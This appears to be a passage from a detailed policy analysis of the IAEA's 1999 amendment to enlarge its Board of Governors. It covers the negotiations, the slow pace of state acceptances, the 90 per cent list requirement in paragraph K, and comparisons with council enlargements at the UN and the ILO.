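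This would have undone another part of the bargain. Benmoussa said the Arab and MESA groups had accepted the new paragraph K only on certain conditions, which returning to six would not meet. Canada suggested stating this dependence explicitly in the Board's report. The Board agreed that its recommendation on paragraph K would apply only if the Conference also agreed on the Board's size and the distribution of seats. It then sent all four drafts to the Conference without choosing between them.

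### How Morocco's draft prevailed

The Conference opened three days later. Benmoussa, who had written one of the drafts, presided over the discussion of all of them as chair of the Committee of the Whole, which debates resolutions before they reach the full Conference. The Conference's President, Kadri of Algeria, submitted a resolution with Morocco's distribution of seats. It reached the committee on 30 September, and the Conference approved it the next day, according to the IAEA's record of the meeting.

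Most of the final negotiations were private, so it is hard to tell exactly why the EU gave way. Iran's delegate thanked the EU for reconsidering its limit of six. The EU probably did so partly because Morocco's draft gave Western Europe two-thirds of an extra seat and met much of Eastern Europe's demand. Six of the EU's associates had already supported an eight-seat text, so the EU would have had to oppose its partners to keep the limit.

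The "blocking third" may also have made Eastern Europe's gains easier to accept. Western Europe, North America, Japan and Australia together held 12 of the 35 seats, exactly enough to block a two-thirds decision when every member voted. On a Board of 43 they would average 12⅔ seats but need 15 votes to block one. Eastern European states that were preparing to join the EU could plausibly supply the missing votes. There is no sign of this calculation in the debates of 1999, but Belgium had made the general point in 1985.

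In a further concession to GRULAC, Kadri read out a statement, which the Conference endorsed, that Latin America and Eastern Europe would take equal turns in their shared floating seat, starting with Latin America. The amendment only names the two areas, so without the statement Eastern Europe could have put forward a candidate every time, and Latin America could have lost a contested election, as Morocco did in 1957. Going first would also give Latin America seven seats for the first two years after the amendment took effect. No such statement covers the two floating seats that Western Europe, Eastern Europe and MESA would share, so those areas would have to arrange their own rotation.

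Ecuador said afterwards that the result did not meet all of GRULAC's expectations, especially on distribution, and hoped that other governments would appreciate the group's decision. Chile's delegate was much angrier. He deplored "the lack of transparency" and complained that the President had taken up a proposal that GRULAC had already rejected in the Board. He also accused Benmoussa of wanting the limelight. He said that with a different chairman a solution might have been difficult to find, but "there would have been a true consensus".

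Syria, which had different objections to the text, also complained that negotiators had excluded many countries and left the committee no time for proper discussion. This makes Chile's account more credible, although both governments were unhappy with the result. Benmoussa told the Conference that his work had "culminated in the resolution of the long-standing problem". Mayhew attributes this remark to the President.

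### Did anyone want the whole package?

Most groups accepted terms they disliked to get others they wanted. African and Arab states wanted seats but had resisted linking them to which states belonged to each area. The United States cared more about Israel's inclusion in an area than about a larger Board. The EU had seen no need for more seats, and GRULAC thought it had received too few. A government with any of these views could join a consensus in Vienna and still see little reason to take the amendment through its parliament.

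The areas with the most to gain could not bring the amendment into force alone. It needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members, or 86 of the 128 in the Board's tables, and Eastern Europe, Africa and MESA had only 67. Even if every state in those areas had accepted it, 19 more acceptances would have had to come from areas that had gained less or had opposed the increase.

Earlier enlargements, however, took effect despite lukewarm support. Canada had no enthusiasm for the first, and 22 states voted against the second or abstained. But states that accepted those amendments knew the new seats would follow once enough others did the same. In 1999 they had no such assurance, because paragraph K made the seats depend on a second agreement that states had not yet reached. Leaving the list for later made the amendment easier to approve but gave states less reason to accept it.

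The package still cannot be the whole explanation, because the amendment on two-year budgets has stalled as well.

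## Why too few states have accepted the amendment

The 1999 amendment has 70 acceptances and needs 122. The IAEA counted 68 in June 2025, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists two more, from Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026. The number needed rises with the Agency's membership, which stood at 182 states on 28 November 2026 according to the IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026). In 1973, when the Agency had 103 members, the amendment of 1970 needed only 69 acceptances.

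### Two different two-thirds

Article XVIII.C of the Statute, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 22 Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires an amendment to be approved by two-thirds of the votes cast and accepted by two-thirds of all members. If 120 of the 182 members vote for or against an amendment, 80 votes are enough to approve it, but 122 states must accept it.

Voting for an amendment and accepting it also involve different people. A delegate in Vienna can vote on instructions from a ministry, but acceptance usually requires a ministry at home to prepare the papers and often a parliament to approve them.

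The target rises by two for every three states that join the Agency. It was 121 when there were 181 members, and it rose to 122 when Timor-Leste joined in the autumn of 2026. The table shows how the target has changed over time, with earlier membership figures based on the joining years in the IAEA's *List of Member States* (2024).

| End of | Acceptances | Members | Acceptances needed | Still missing |
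|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1 | 128 | 86 | 85 |
| 2004 | 41 | 138 | 92 | 51 |
| 2009 | 50 | 151 | 101 | 51 |
| 2014 | 60 | 162 | 108 | 48 |
| 2019 | 62 | 171 | 114 | 52 |
| 2024 | 67 | 180 | 120 | 53 |
| November 2026 | 70 | 182 | 122 | 52 |

Since the end of 2004, another 29 states have accepted the amendment, but the number of acceptances required has risen by 30, so the amendment is now one acceptance further from entry into force.

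Growth in membership only partly explains why the amendment has not taken effect. Of the 128 states that had joined by the end of 1999, 67 have accepted it. If no state had joined since, the number of acceptances required would have stayed at 86, and the amendment would still be 19 short.

The newcomers have made the required number of acceptances harder to reach because so few of them have accepted the amendment. Of the 54, only Honduras, San Marino and Turkmenistan have done so, each of them years after joining. A joining state already has to deposit an acceptance of the Statute, and it could deposit one for the amendment on the same day. If all 54 had done this, the amendment would now have 121 acceptances, one short of the 122 it needs.

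The target cannot rise much further. Only 13 states are non-members, according to the IAEA's list of states' participation, among them North Korea, South Sudan and several Pacific island states. If all 13 joined, the target would be 130.

### A quick start, then almost nothing

About eight states a year accepted the amendment until the end of 2004. Malta was first, in December 1999, and the Republic of Korea, Morocco, Slovenia, Japan and Pakistan followed by June 2000. Most of these governments had worked on the text. Morocco and Pakistan had each drafted a version of it, Slovenia had chaired the Board, and Korea probably expected a designated seat.

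Mayhew's average of fewer than two acceptances a year is right for the period since 2004 but not for the first five years. Nineteen states accepted the amendment between 2005 and 2014, but only two, San Marino and Kazakhstan, did so from 2015 to the end of 2021.

Even the relatively quick early acceptances were slow by the Agency's earlier standards. The 1970 amendment entered into force after 32 months, by which time about 69 states must have accepted it. Only 29 had accepted the 1999 amendment after the same period, at the start of June 2002. Whatever has held the amendment back was therefore already present in the first three years, before repeated failure could have discouraged states.

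The pace has picked up a little but is still very slow. Seven states accepted the amendment between July 2023 and April 2026: Uzbekistan, Namibia, Burkina Faso, Turkmenistan, Honduras, Niger and Senegal. The change log of the Dutch Treaty Database records six of them individually and shows no reservations from those six. At the rate of seven acceptances in the four years since the end of 2022, the 52 still needed would take about thirty years, even if no other state joined the Agency.

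### Europe has accepted and most of the world has not

If governments accepted the amendment according to what it offered them, Africa, MESA and Eastern Europe would be at the top of the next table. The table also shows acceptances of the amendment on two-year budgets, taken from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute*. There is no official list of states by area, so the membership column follows the groups as they are known. It places three recent members by location, with the Maldives in MESA and the Cook Islands and Timor-Leste in SEAP.

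| Area | Members | Average seats gained | Accepted enlargement | Accepted two-year budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 25 | 0.67 | 25 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 2.17 | 16 | 16 |
| North America | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Far East | 8 | 0.67 | 3 | 3 |
| Latin America | 32 | 0.5 | 9 | 6 |
| Africa | 50 | 1.67 | 10 | 6 |
| MESA | 19 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SEAP | 11 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| No area group | 12 | not applicable | 3 | 0 |
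| Total | 182 | 8 | 70 | 62 |

Every Western European member has accepted the enlargement, including Monaco and the Holy See. Every member of the European Union has also accepted it, although in September 1999 the EU would have preferred no extra seats. In Africa, which had been asking for more seats since 1977, one state in five has accepted, and in MESA only Afghanistan and Pakistan have. Of the five countries that made the original request, Libya and Pakistan have accepted, while Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria have not. Sudan, which submitted the African Group's proposal in 1997, has not accepted either.

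African states could supply most of the acceptances still needed. If the 40 that have not accepted did so, only 12 more would be required, and Latin America alone has 23 states that could provide them. In 1999 the areas with the most to gain had too few states to bring the amendment into force, but Europe has since provided 41 acceptances, and most of the states yet to accept are now those the enlargement was supposed to help.

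Of the thirteen states designated for 2025–26, eight have accepted the amendment and five have not: Australia, China, India, Russia and the United States. Every state's acceptance counts equally, so these five have no veto. Their non-acceptance may still matter as a signal, particularly that of the United States, which is the depositary for acceptances but has not submitted its own.

### What the budget amendment can show

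The amendment on two-year budgets offers the closest comparison with the enlargement. Both date from the same day, according to the IAEA's *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut* (2025), and both need the same number of acceptances, but the budget amendment does not change the Board's seats and has no paragraph K.

Acceptances of the enlargement and of the budget amendment rose at almost the same pace until 2022. The IAEA (2005) counted 38 acceptances of the budget amendment in September 2005, when the enlargement had 42. In June 2022 the IAEA (2022) counted 61, and the enlargement had 63. The gap has widened since then because six of the seven latest states accepted only the enlargement.

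Acceptance seems to depend much more on which governments deal with treaty paperwork than on which ones want seats on the Board. The budget amendment has never gone well ahead of the enlargement, as it should have if dislike of a larger Board or of paragraph K were the main thing holding governments back. The regional pattern is also nearly the same for both amendments. The same 41 European states have accepted both, while the other 134 members have supplied 29 acceptances for the enlargement and 21 for the budget amendment.

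The comparison has a weakness, though, because the two counts are not independent. Of the 56 states that have accepted both amendments, 51 deposited both acceptances on the same day, so their governments evidently handled the two together. A government that disliked the enlargement might therefore have accepted neither amendment, even if it had no objection to the budget amendment.

The budget amendment may also have attracted few acceptances because hardly anyone has a reason to care about it. It saves some administrative effort and gives no government anything to announce at home. The enlargement amendment offers eight seats on an important council and ought to have attracted many more acceptances, but it has only eight more. Finally, both counts come from a period when the list of areas had not been agreed, so we cannot infer from them how many states would accept the enlargement if the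 list were settled and the seats were certain to follow.

### Which reasons hold up

Domestic procedure must explain some of the delay, because accepting an amendment takes time from lawyers and legislators. Belgium, for example, had supported a Board of 44 in the 1980s and belonged to the EU when the EU welcomed the 1999 decision, but it accepted the amendment only in January 2022. Denmark took until 2010 and Portugal until 2013. None of these governments seems to have had any objection, and they had more urgent things to do.

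But the burden can't be very heavy if Liechtenstein managed it within thirteen months. Singapore, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia have not accepted either amendment, so small or poor governments are not the only ones that have failed to act. In the United States, an amendment to the Statute would presumably need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. That is a real obstacle, but it was no smaller for the three earlier enlargements.

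The amendment does not lapse, and states have no deadline for accepting it. Old acceptances therefore remain valid, including Libya's, which dates from 2007, under a government that fell four years later. But without a deadline, acceptance never becomes more urgent. In 2005 the Republic of Korea's delegate complained that states "should not conduct themselves indefinitely as though there were no agreement", according to Mayhew, but nothing in the Statute stops them from doing so.

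Article XVIII.C set no deadline for the earlier enlargements either, and they took effect. The lack of a deadline probably matters most when governments only mildly favour an amendment.

The amendment would bring a single African state only a small gain. With 50 members in the area, a full rotation through the elected seats takes about 22.6 years at present and would take about 19.2 under the amendment. If states took equal turns, each would spend 10.4 per cent of its time on the Board instead of 8.8 per cent, or about six more days a year. A state would get this extra time even if it were not among the 122 whose acceptances brought the amendment into force. And while 52 acceptances are missing, a minister could not show that one more had brought the new seats any closer.

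States with a larger individual stake behaved differently. Argentina, Brazil, the Republic of Korea and South Africa could each expect to hold a designated seat more securely, and all four have accepted. Israel and the Central Asian states also stood to gain, because the list of areas would give them a place they could not get by asking. Israel accepted in 2014, Kazakhstan in 2019 while it still belonged to no group, Uzbekistan in 2023 and Turkmenistan in 2024. However, nine of the twelve states that still have no group have not accepted, which fits the general pattern of small governments leaving such things undone.

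This explanation fits Africa better than Europe. Individual European states gain just as little, yet every western European state accepted the amendment. EU governments had at least publicly committed themselves to the package, and they had one another to keep up with.

**Dislike of a larger Board.** Governments' positions in 1999 are a poor guide to what they did afterwards. The EU and Russia both set a limit of six extra seats, but the EU states later accepted the amendment's eight and Russia did not. China, which had asked for seven, has not accepted the amendment either. The United States agreed to the compromise reluctantly, but when Iran attacked the Board's composition between 2015 and 2019, the American delegation defended the 1999 resolution as "the appropriate process" for changing that composition.

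The five designated states that have not accepted the amendment already sit on the Board every year. It would give them nothing and dilute their vote from one in 35 to one in 43. That is a plausible reason for not accepting it, but France, Germany, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom were in the same position and accepted within two years.

The clearest signs of deliberate refusal come from Australia, Ecuador, Iran, Kenya, Seychelles and Syria, which accepted the budget amendment but not the enlargement. Since they completed the acceptance procedure for one amendment, the procedure alone doesn't explain why they didn't accept the other. Four of them had complained in 1999, Iran and Syria about paragraph K, and Australia and Ecuador about the distribution of seats.

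None of the eleven Arab members of MESA has accepted the amendment either, although the area would gain two seats. In July 1998 Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Agency's Arab members that they could live with "any solution" that did not place Israel in MESA before there was peace in the Middle East. But paragraph K cannot explain why all eleven have held back, because ten of them, all but Syria, have not accepted the budget amendment either. A government that feared the list would also have little need to withhold its acceptance, since it could oppose the list itself later.

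Doubt about paragraph K may discourage acceptance more among states that do not object to the paragraph than among those that do. A foreign ministry in West Africa or the Caribbean could reasonably see little reason to ask its parliament to approve seats that will not exist until 90 per cent of voting members agree on which region Israel belongs to. This is hard to test, because a ministry that reasons this way is hard to distinguish from one that has forgotten the amendment.

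Some governments now argue that the amendment, designed for an Agency of 128 members, no longer suits one of 182. Iran has gone furthest, criticising since 2015 what it calls the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of the technically advanced states. Mayhew reads this as a demand to rethink the whole Board rather than to bring the amendment into force. The argument is fair, but it can only explain recent inaction, because acceptances had already fallen well behind the pace of the 1970 amendment by 2002, when the text was three years old.

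Low priority therefore seems to explain most of the shortfall, partly because there is no deadline and each state would gain little. Objections to the amendment's contents explain a minority. Even if the 17 MESA members that have not accepted it never did, and Australia, China, Russia and the United States also held out, the missing 52 acceptances could still come from the 91 other states yet to accept.

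### Efforts to collect acceptances

Most of those 91 states have probably not decided against the amendment, so they might still be persuaded to accept it. For a long time, though, few efforts to persuade them went beyond resolutions. The General Conference has urged acceptance "as soon as possible" in wording that has hardly changed since 2005, as Mayhew notes, and the secretariat produced its fourteenth progress report in 2025.

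Reminders of this kind appear to have almost no effect. The Conference issued them even more often for the budget amendment, and its 2023 decision cites one from each of the previous eighteen sessions (IAEA, 2023). Yet in 2016 the IAEA reported that no state had accepted that amendment since its previous report (IAEA, 2016).

Delegations also spend little time on the subject. The committee's discussion of Article VI at the 2023 session takes up three paragraphs in the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2023), compared with 36 for Kazakhstan's item on sovereign equality.

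More recently, the Director General, Rafael Grossi, has raised the amendment in bilateral meetings, and the Agency's legal office has offered to help governments draft the necessary legislation, the IAEA reported in July 2025. Member states organised an event to promote the amendment alongside the 2024 General Conference. A leaflet from the legal office explains where to send an acceptance and includes an appeal from Grossi to bring the amendment into force "at an early date".

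The timing suggests that some of this is working. Three states accepted the amendment between the start of 2015 and June 2023, and seven did in the following 34 months, four of them African. It is hard to tell how much the help contributed, because Kazakhstan was campaigning in the same years and the Conference also called for acceptances in a resolution of September 2023. Uzbekistan, the first of the seven, deposited its acceptance two months before that resolution. But 40 African states have still not accepted, and help with drafting addresses the right problem if their governments have been too busy to get round to it.

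## The list of states by area and the 90 per cent vote

Even if 52 more states accepted the amendment, the Board would still have 35 members, because paragraph K, at the end of the amended Article VI, also requires an agreed list of states by area before the new seats can be added.

### What paragraph K requires

Paragraph K delays only paragraph A, the part of Article VI that sets the number of seats and shares them out. Under the text the IAEA published in October 1999, paragraph A takes effect when two-thirds of the members have accepted the amendment and the Conference has confirmed a list that the Board has already adopted. The list must cover "all Member States", of which there are now 182, and assign each to one of the eight areas.

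Both organs must approve the list by 90 per cent of those present and voting. They have no deadline, and paragraph K does not assign anyone to draft the list.

The second sentence makes the list hard to change. Any change again needs a 90 per cent vote in both organs, which may act "only after a consensus on the proposed change" within any area it affects. Moving a state from one area to another presumably affects both areas, so a single objector in either could block the move.

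Adding a new member to the list would also seem to count as a change. The Agency has gained about two members a year since 1999, so such changes would be frequent, and one state in an area could keep a newcomer off the list. The amendment would therefore assign an area to the states that have none today, but not necessarily to those that join later.

The 90 per cent rule applies only to the list that brings in the new seats. As Blix confirmed in 1996, the Board and the Conference can already assign states to areas, and most of their decisions need only a simple majority. A list adopted that way could govern elections to the present Board, but it would not satisfy paragraph K.

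### From two-thirds to 90 per cent

In a statement in October 1997, the Conference again asked for proposals that would assign every member state to an area (IAEA, 1997). Canada's package that year would have attached a complete list of states by area to the amendment. According to Mayhew, the list would have followed "geographic proximity", which would have put Israel in MESA, and any government that accepted the amendment would also have accepted the list.

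In June 1998, Japan proposed a version of paragraph K that left the list for later and required two-thirds of the votes in each organ to approve it. Changing the list afterwards would also have required a two-thirds vote, as well as the consent of the state concerned. The proposal is printed in the IAEA's *Report of the Board of Governors on Article VI of the Statute* (1998).

The delay was deliberate. That September, Japan's delegate told the Board that the main aim was to have a political settlement in the Middle East before the enlargement took effect, but that governments could start accepting the amendment at once. Morocco's delegate, Benmoussa, thought the question of groups could wait for "another generation of diplomats", according to the IAEA's record of the debate.

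Japan's text favoured Israel, because a two-thirds vote could have placed it in MESA against the wishes of most states in the area, and nobody could then have moved it without its consent. Pakistan's delegate objected that it made no sense to require a state's consent for a change of group when the Statute lets the Agency suspend a state's rights of membership without it. He wanted the groups themselves to draft the first list.

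Yuji Ikeda of Japan, then the Board's chairman, tried to reassure the groups with a statement for the Conference's President to read out. Under it, the chairman of the Board would prepare the list in consultation with the groups, and political consultations among states would respect "their wishes". Benmoussa took this to mean that a state could be placed in an area for elections without any right to attend the political meetings of that area's group. India's delegate thought it would force MESA to accept a list that nobody had yet seen. Mayhew describes the statement as a recommendation from the Board, but according to the IAEA's report, the Board could not agree on it.

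Gregorič, the next chairman, wrote to the most active governments on 17 May 1999 with a different solution. He raised the majority to 90 per cent, both for the first list and for later changes, and removed the requirement for the state's consent. He argued that the President's statement would no longer be needed. Dropping the statement also removed the only provision on who would draft the list.

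The higher threshold won over governments that had rejected any link between seats and groups eight months earlier. The Arab ambassadors in Vienna called the proposal the best so far, and the African Group offered to co-sponsor it if the Board grew by at least seven seats. Their letters are in the IAEA's 1999 report from the Board, which also includes Gregorič's estimate that four votes on the Board or about ten in the Conference could block a list.

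By 21 June the text also required any area affected by a later change to agree to it by consensus. Slovenia formally proposed this version on 25 June, and the Conference adopted it in October. The table compares the drafts, assuming that all 35 Board members and all 128 states then in the Agency voted.

| Draft | First list | Later changes | Votes that could block the first list |
|---|---|---|---|
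| Japan, June 1998 | Two-thirds | Two-thirds, with the consent of the state concerned | 12 on the Board or 43 in the Conference |
| Gregorič, May 1999 | 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 4 or 13 |
| Slovenia, June 1999 (adopted) | 90 per cent | 90 per cent, after consensus in any area affected | 4 or 13 |
| MESA, June 1999 | 90 per cent, after consensus in any area affected | The same | One objector in an affected area |

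Gregorič's first draft took away Israel's power to refuse a move, although four friendly votes on the Board could still have blocked one. The consensus clause restored that power in another form. If the first list put Israel in MESA, any change to the area would need Israel's agreement. But if the list put Israel in Western Europe, any Arab state in MESA, or Iran, could keep it out of MESA permanently. Most of the dispute over Israel therefore shifted to where the first list would place it.

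This explains why MESA wanted consensus for the first list too. India, which chaired the group, wrote on 28 June that applying the same principle throughout would make paragraph K "symmetrical, elegant and equitable". It would also have let each member of the group keep its veto over applicants, which would have defeated the purpose of the link for Israel and the United States. Iraq thought even this too weak and asked for "unanimity" instead of "consensus".

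The wording came from Iran. Its delegate told the Board in September that MESA had adopted his proposal but had gone back to Slovenia's text "owing to certain subsequent developments", which he did not explain.

### Israel's letter and MESA's condition

Israel's ambassador, Amir, wrote to Gregorič on 21 June that he considered Japan's original text the fairest but could accept the new one "in a spirit of cooperation".

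MESA accepted it on 13 September, with reservations from Iran and two other members, later named as Iraq and Syria. The group also asked for an assurance that Israel's inclusion in MESA would be "conditional on a successful conclusion of the Middle East peace process".

Nine days later the Board argued over whether to mention this condition in its report. India's delegate, speaking for MESA, said Gregorič had already given the assurance and that the report should record it. In the IAEA's record, Gregorič neither confirms nor denies this and suggests attaching the correspondence instead. Syria wanted the report to state that MESA's acceptance depended on peace. Amir replied that the agreement was fragile and that Israel would reconsider its position if the Board added qualifications.

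Australia's delegate saw no need for any. He said that if MESA's members were unhappy with the state of affairs in the Middle East, they could withhold their support, and the 90 per cent majority would fail. The Board settled on a sentence noting that "several members urged full regard" to the attached letters.

MESA therefore had no binding promise. A chairman's assurance could not commit the states that would vote on a list years later, and paragraph K does not mention a peace process. Australia's argument was more reliable because it depended only on votes. That argument also helps explain how both sides could accept the same text. Israel gained a rule that no new seats would exist until it had an area, while its opponents could expect to postpone the decision indefinitely.

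The assurance would also be hard to carry out under paragraph K. The list has to place every state, so Israel could not be left off it until there was peace. Either the enlargement would have to wait for peace, or the list would place Israel in another area, and moving it to MESA later would need consensus among MESA's members.

### How few votes can block a list

| Organ and votes cast | Votes needed | Votes that block |
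|---|---|---|
| Board, 24 (a quorum, all voting) | 22 | 3 |
| Board, 35 | 32 | 4 |
| Conference, 92 (a quorum, all voting) | 83 | 10 |
| Conference, 150 | 135 | 16 |
| Conference, 182 | 164 | 19 |

A government that dislikes a list can abstain without blocking it, and in a poorly attended Conference, 83 states, fewer than half the members, could confirm one. But low turnout also reduces the number of opponents needed to block a list. Gregorič's estimate that about ten would be enough implies that he expected fewer than 100 of the 128 members at the time to vote.

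Two recent votes on other subjects suggest how demanding the 90 per cent threshold is. The Board's resolution on Iran in November 2025 reportedly passed by 19 votes to 3, or 86 per cent, which would have fallen short. Kazakhstan's resolution on states without a group passed in 2023 by 99 votes to 2, or 98 per cent, but would have had 85 per cent if its 16 abstainers had voted no. That resolution only encouraged groups to be flexible, whereas a list would determine which states they include.

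MESA always has at least three seats on the Board, so its members would need at most one ally to block a list if they voted together. They might not vote together, since India said in 1999 that it recognised Israel's right to belong to an area group.

Arab states could also block a list in the Conference. Eleven of them are in MESA, and Algeria, Egypt, Libya, Morocco, Sudan and Tunisia are in the African Group. With Iran they have 18 votes, and 16 would be enough to block a list if 150 states voted. Better relations with Israel would not necessarily divide them. Egypt and Jordan had already signed peace treaties with Israel when Kuwait set out the Arab members' common position in July 1998, in the letter that the IAEA circulated.

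### The objections of 1 October 1999

Iran, Syria and Iraq repeated their objections in the Conference just before it adopted the amendment, according to the IAEA's summary record of the meeting.

Iran's delegate, Salehi, complained that paragraph K required 90 per cent of those voting but did not mention a quorum. This objection is weak because the Statute already sets a quorum for each organ, and nothing in paragraph K suspends these rules. The quorum for the Conference is a majority of the members.

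Salehi's other objection concerned the order of the two conditions. He thought the text required the acceptances and the list to be complete at the same time, and proposed that the Conference confirm the list only "then", after the acceptances. The text allows either condition to be met first, although both must be met before the seats exist. His wording also would not have solved the problem he had identified, because the enlargement would still have depended on the list.

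He did not mention a better reason to leave the list until last. A list confirmed early would go out of date whenever a state joined the Agency, and adding the new member could require consensus in its area. If the Conference had confirmed a complete list in early 2026, for instance, it would probably have had to add Timor-Leste that autumn.

Syria's delegate, Othman, wanted to remove the link. He proposed ending the first sentence after the requirement for acceptances and starting a new one with the words "The General Conference confirms a list". The seats would then have followed automatically once enough states had accepted the amendment, and confirming the list would have been a separate task, with no consequences if it failed. Israel's supporters could hardly have agreed to that. Even with his wording, the amendment would not be in force today, because too few states have accepted it.

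Syria had also objected in June that a 90 per cent majority was unprecedented in international forums. It preferred a majority of two-thirds of all member states, not just those voting. This would have made a list harder to vote down, but absences and abstentions would have counted against it. Kazakhstan's resolution would have failed by this standard because only 56 per cent of member states supported it.

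Iraq's delegate, Al-Hadithi, argued that the 90 per cent rule contradicted Article V.C of the Statute, which requires a two-thirds majority on a few questions and a simple majority on everything else. The drafting is inconsistent, but this probably has little legal effect, because paragraph K would be part of the same Statute and lawyers normally read a specific rule as an exception to a general one.

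Al-Hadithi also insisted that a group's members must all agree on its composition, and said Israel's nuclear arsenal and its refusal to join the NPT threatened the other states in MESA. Paragraph K overrides the group's control of the first list, as he feared. In 1998 Iran's delegate had doubted that any UN organisation placed states in groups by voting, but the full memberships of UNESCO and two other UN agencies already decided such questions.

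### The case for the link

Enlarging the Board would not help a state that could not compete for the new seats, so Peter Walker, who chaired the Board in 1997, considered it unavoidable to settle at the same time which states belonged to which area. The EU agreed that each state had a right to belong to an area, but added that this did not guarantee nomination or election.

When groups asked for more seats, they also counted states they had not admitted. Jordan justified MESA's demand for eight extra seats partly by the number of Central Asian countries that had joined the Agency, yet Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan remained outside every group. The tables that the Board used in September 1999, printed in the IAEA's record of the final day, divide all 128 member states among the eight areas, so they must include Israel in one of them. If counting these states helps a group justify its seats, it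 seems fair to let them compete for those seats.

The link was also the only leverage that Israel and its supporters had, because the groups would have had little reason to settle their membership once the new seats existed.

However, the link penalises states that have no part in the dispute. Benmoussa gave the example of the Republic of Korea, whose nuclear facilities he had recently visited. He thought it clearly deserved a designated seat, but it would have to wait for a settlement in the Middle East. He also predicted that a group forced to accept a member would stop meeting, meet in secret or break up.

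His alternative was to apply the link only to MESA. The other areas would get their seats at once, and MESA would get its own after settling its membership. India's delegate replied that this would leave MESA further behind, although its under-representation was one of the main reasons for enlarging the Board. He also asked whether adding MESA's seats later would need another amendment.

A regional link would have been fairer to the other seven areas, but it would not have solved their present problems. Several of the states without a group probably belong in SEAP or the Far East, so MESA was not the only area whose membership was unsettled. The link also would not have put much more pressure on MESA, which already stands to gain two seats if a list passes. That prospect has not persuaded Israel's opponents to accept one.

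### Is a list any closer?

Five of the 17 states that had no group in August 2023 have since joined one. Each admission leaves one fewer placement that could be disputed. But Kazakhstan joined the Far East although the Group of Friends had proposed Eastern Europe, so a state's place on a list remains negotiable until a group admits it.

In a 2023 resolution, reprinted in the IAEA's *Supplementary item for inclusion in the provisional agenda* (2024), the Conference invited the secretariat to help the Group of Friends develop a complete list. No list has been adopted. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft existed, some said the subject was too sensitive for there to be one, while others said there were several drafts.

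Most of the twelve remaining states might find it easier to win a 90 per cent vote than admission to a group, because a single objector cannot block the vote. If only one or two Far Eastern states objected to Kyrgyzstan, for example, the Board and the Conference could still place it in the Far East group.

The six Pacific islands are harder to place because they would lengthen the wait for a seat so much. Most of them would join SEAP or the Far East, which average six seats on the Board. These two groups have about 17 members between them, just enough to block a list if 150 states voted. They are unlikely to vote as a bloc, since Japan supports admission in principle and the newest existing members of each group once had no group. But the other member states could not simply ignore the two groups' objections.

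Israel remains the hardest case because opponents could block its placement in either likely region. Western Europe has 25 members and eight Board seats, so it could reject a list that put Israel there as easily as the Arab states could reject one that put it in MESA. Israel might not want to be placed in Western Europe anyway. At the UN it could start with temporary membership of the Western group, but paragraph K does not provide for a trial period.

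## How other organisations change the size of their councils

Other international organisations also add council seats by a vote of their full membership, but they differ in what must then happen before a state can take a new seat. At the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the seats added in 1973 existed as soon as its Conference voted. Most UN agencies, like the IAEA, wait for two-thirds of their members to ratify the change. At the UN itself and the International Labour Organization (ILO), those two-thirds must include some of the most powerful states. None of these bodies requires a second vote like the one in paragraph K.

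### Where powerful states must ratify

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, two-thirds of the members must ratify an amendment, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". Any one of these five members can therefore block an enlargement by not ratifying it. Yet the amendment that enlarged the Council was adopted on 17 December 1963 and entered into force on 31 August 1965, according to the protocol published by the United Nations (1966).

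The vote in the General Assembly gave little sign that the amendment would be ratified so quickly. Of the five permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. The Soviet Union nevertheless became the first of the five to ratify, in February 1965, and the United States the last, on the day the amendment took effect. By then 93 states had ratified, well over two-thirds of the membership, so the only thing still missing at the end was a permanent member's ratification.

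The permanent members kept their seats and vetoes. Both sides in the Cold War also wanted the goodwill of the new African and Asian members, who would have known which governments to blame if the enlargement failed. In 1965, American senators were told in the US Senate's *United Nations Charter Amendments* that the change would bring the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council into balance with a larger UN. The Assembly had also asked governments to ratify by 1 September 1965, and they met the deadline on 31 August.

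The Charter has been amended only two other times, both listed in the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. A second enlargement of the Economic and Social Council took 21 months, from 1971 to 1973. The other amendment, adopted in 1965, corrected a voting figure in Article 109 that no longer matched the larger Security Council. It took two and a half years, longer than either enlargement, although hardly anyone could have objected to it. The IAEA's amendment on two-year budgets was also slow despite being uncontroversial.

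The ILO, in which employers and workers vote alongside governments, has a similar clause. Its Governing Body has 56 members, half of them governments, and ten of the government seats belong permanently to the "Members of chief industrial importance". An amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including five of the ten with permanent seats. According to a letter from the ILO's legal adviser acknowledging Estonia's ratification, the present threshold is 125 of 187 members.

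Of the enlargements the ILO has adopted under this clause, one took effect in just over two years, while another is still not in force after forty. The 1972 amendment added eight seats to a Governing Body of 48 and kept the ten permanent seats. The Conference adopted it on 22 June 1972, and it entered into force on 1 November 1974, according to the University of North Texas Libraries' *International Labor Organization, amendment of constitution*. The 1986 amendment would double the Governing Body to 112 members and abolish the permanent seats. Well over a hundred states had ratified it by the early 2020s, but they included only two of the ten states with permanent seats, India and Italy.

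The ratification clause was the same both times, so it cannot by itself explain why one amendment took 28 months and the other is still pending after forty years. The 1986 amendment asked the ILO's ten states of chief industrial importance to give up their permanent seats, and at least five of them had to ratify it. Doubling the Governing Body may also have put some governments off, but that would not explain why support is so much weaker among the ten than among other members.

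The ILO may have found a partial way round this, because its Governing Body, rather than its constitution, decides which states are the ten. According to the ILO's *تقرير رئيس مجلس الادارة 2025 2026* (2026), the Governing Body resolved in the spring of 2026 to make a new determination and put the decision on its agenda for November. It also invited the Director-General to propose how to appoint a committee of experts. If the new ten included more states that have ratified, the 1986 amendment would come closer to entering into force without any further ratifications, though the states that stood to lose their places would presumably foresee this.

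### Where any two-thirds will do

The World Health Organization (WHO), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) do not require any particular state to ratify an enlargement of their councils. None of these UN agencies has enlarged its council quickly in recent decades.

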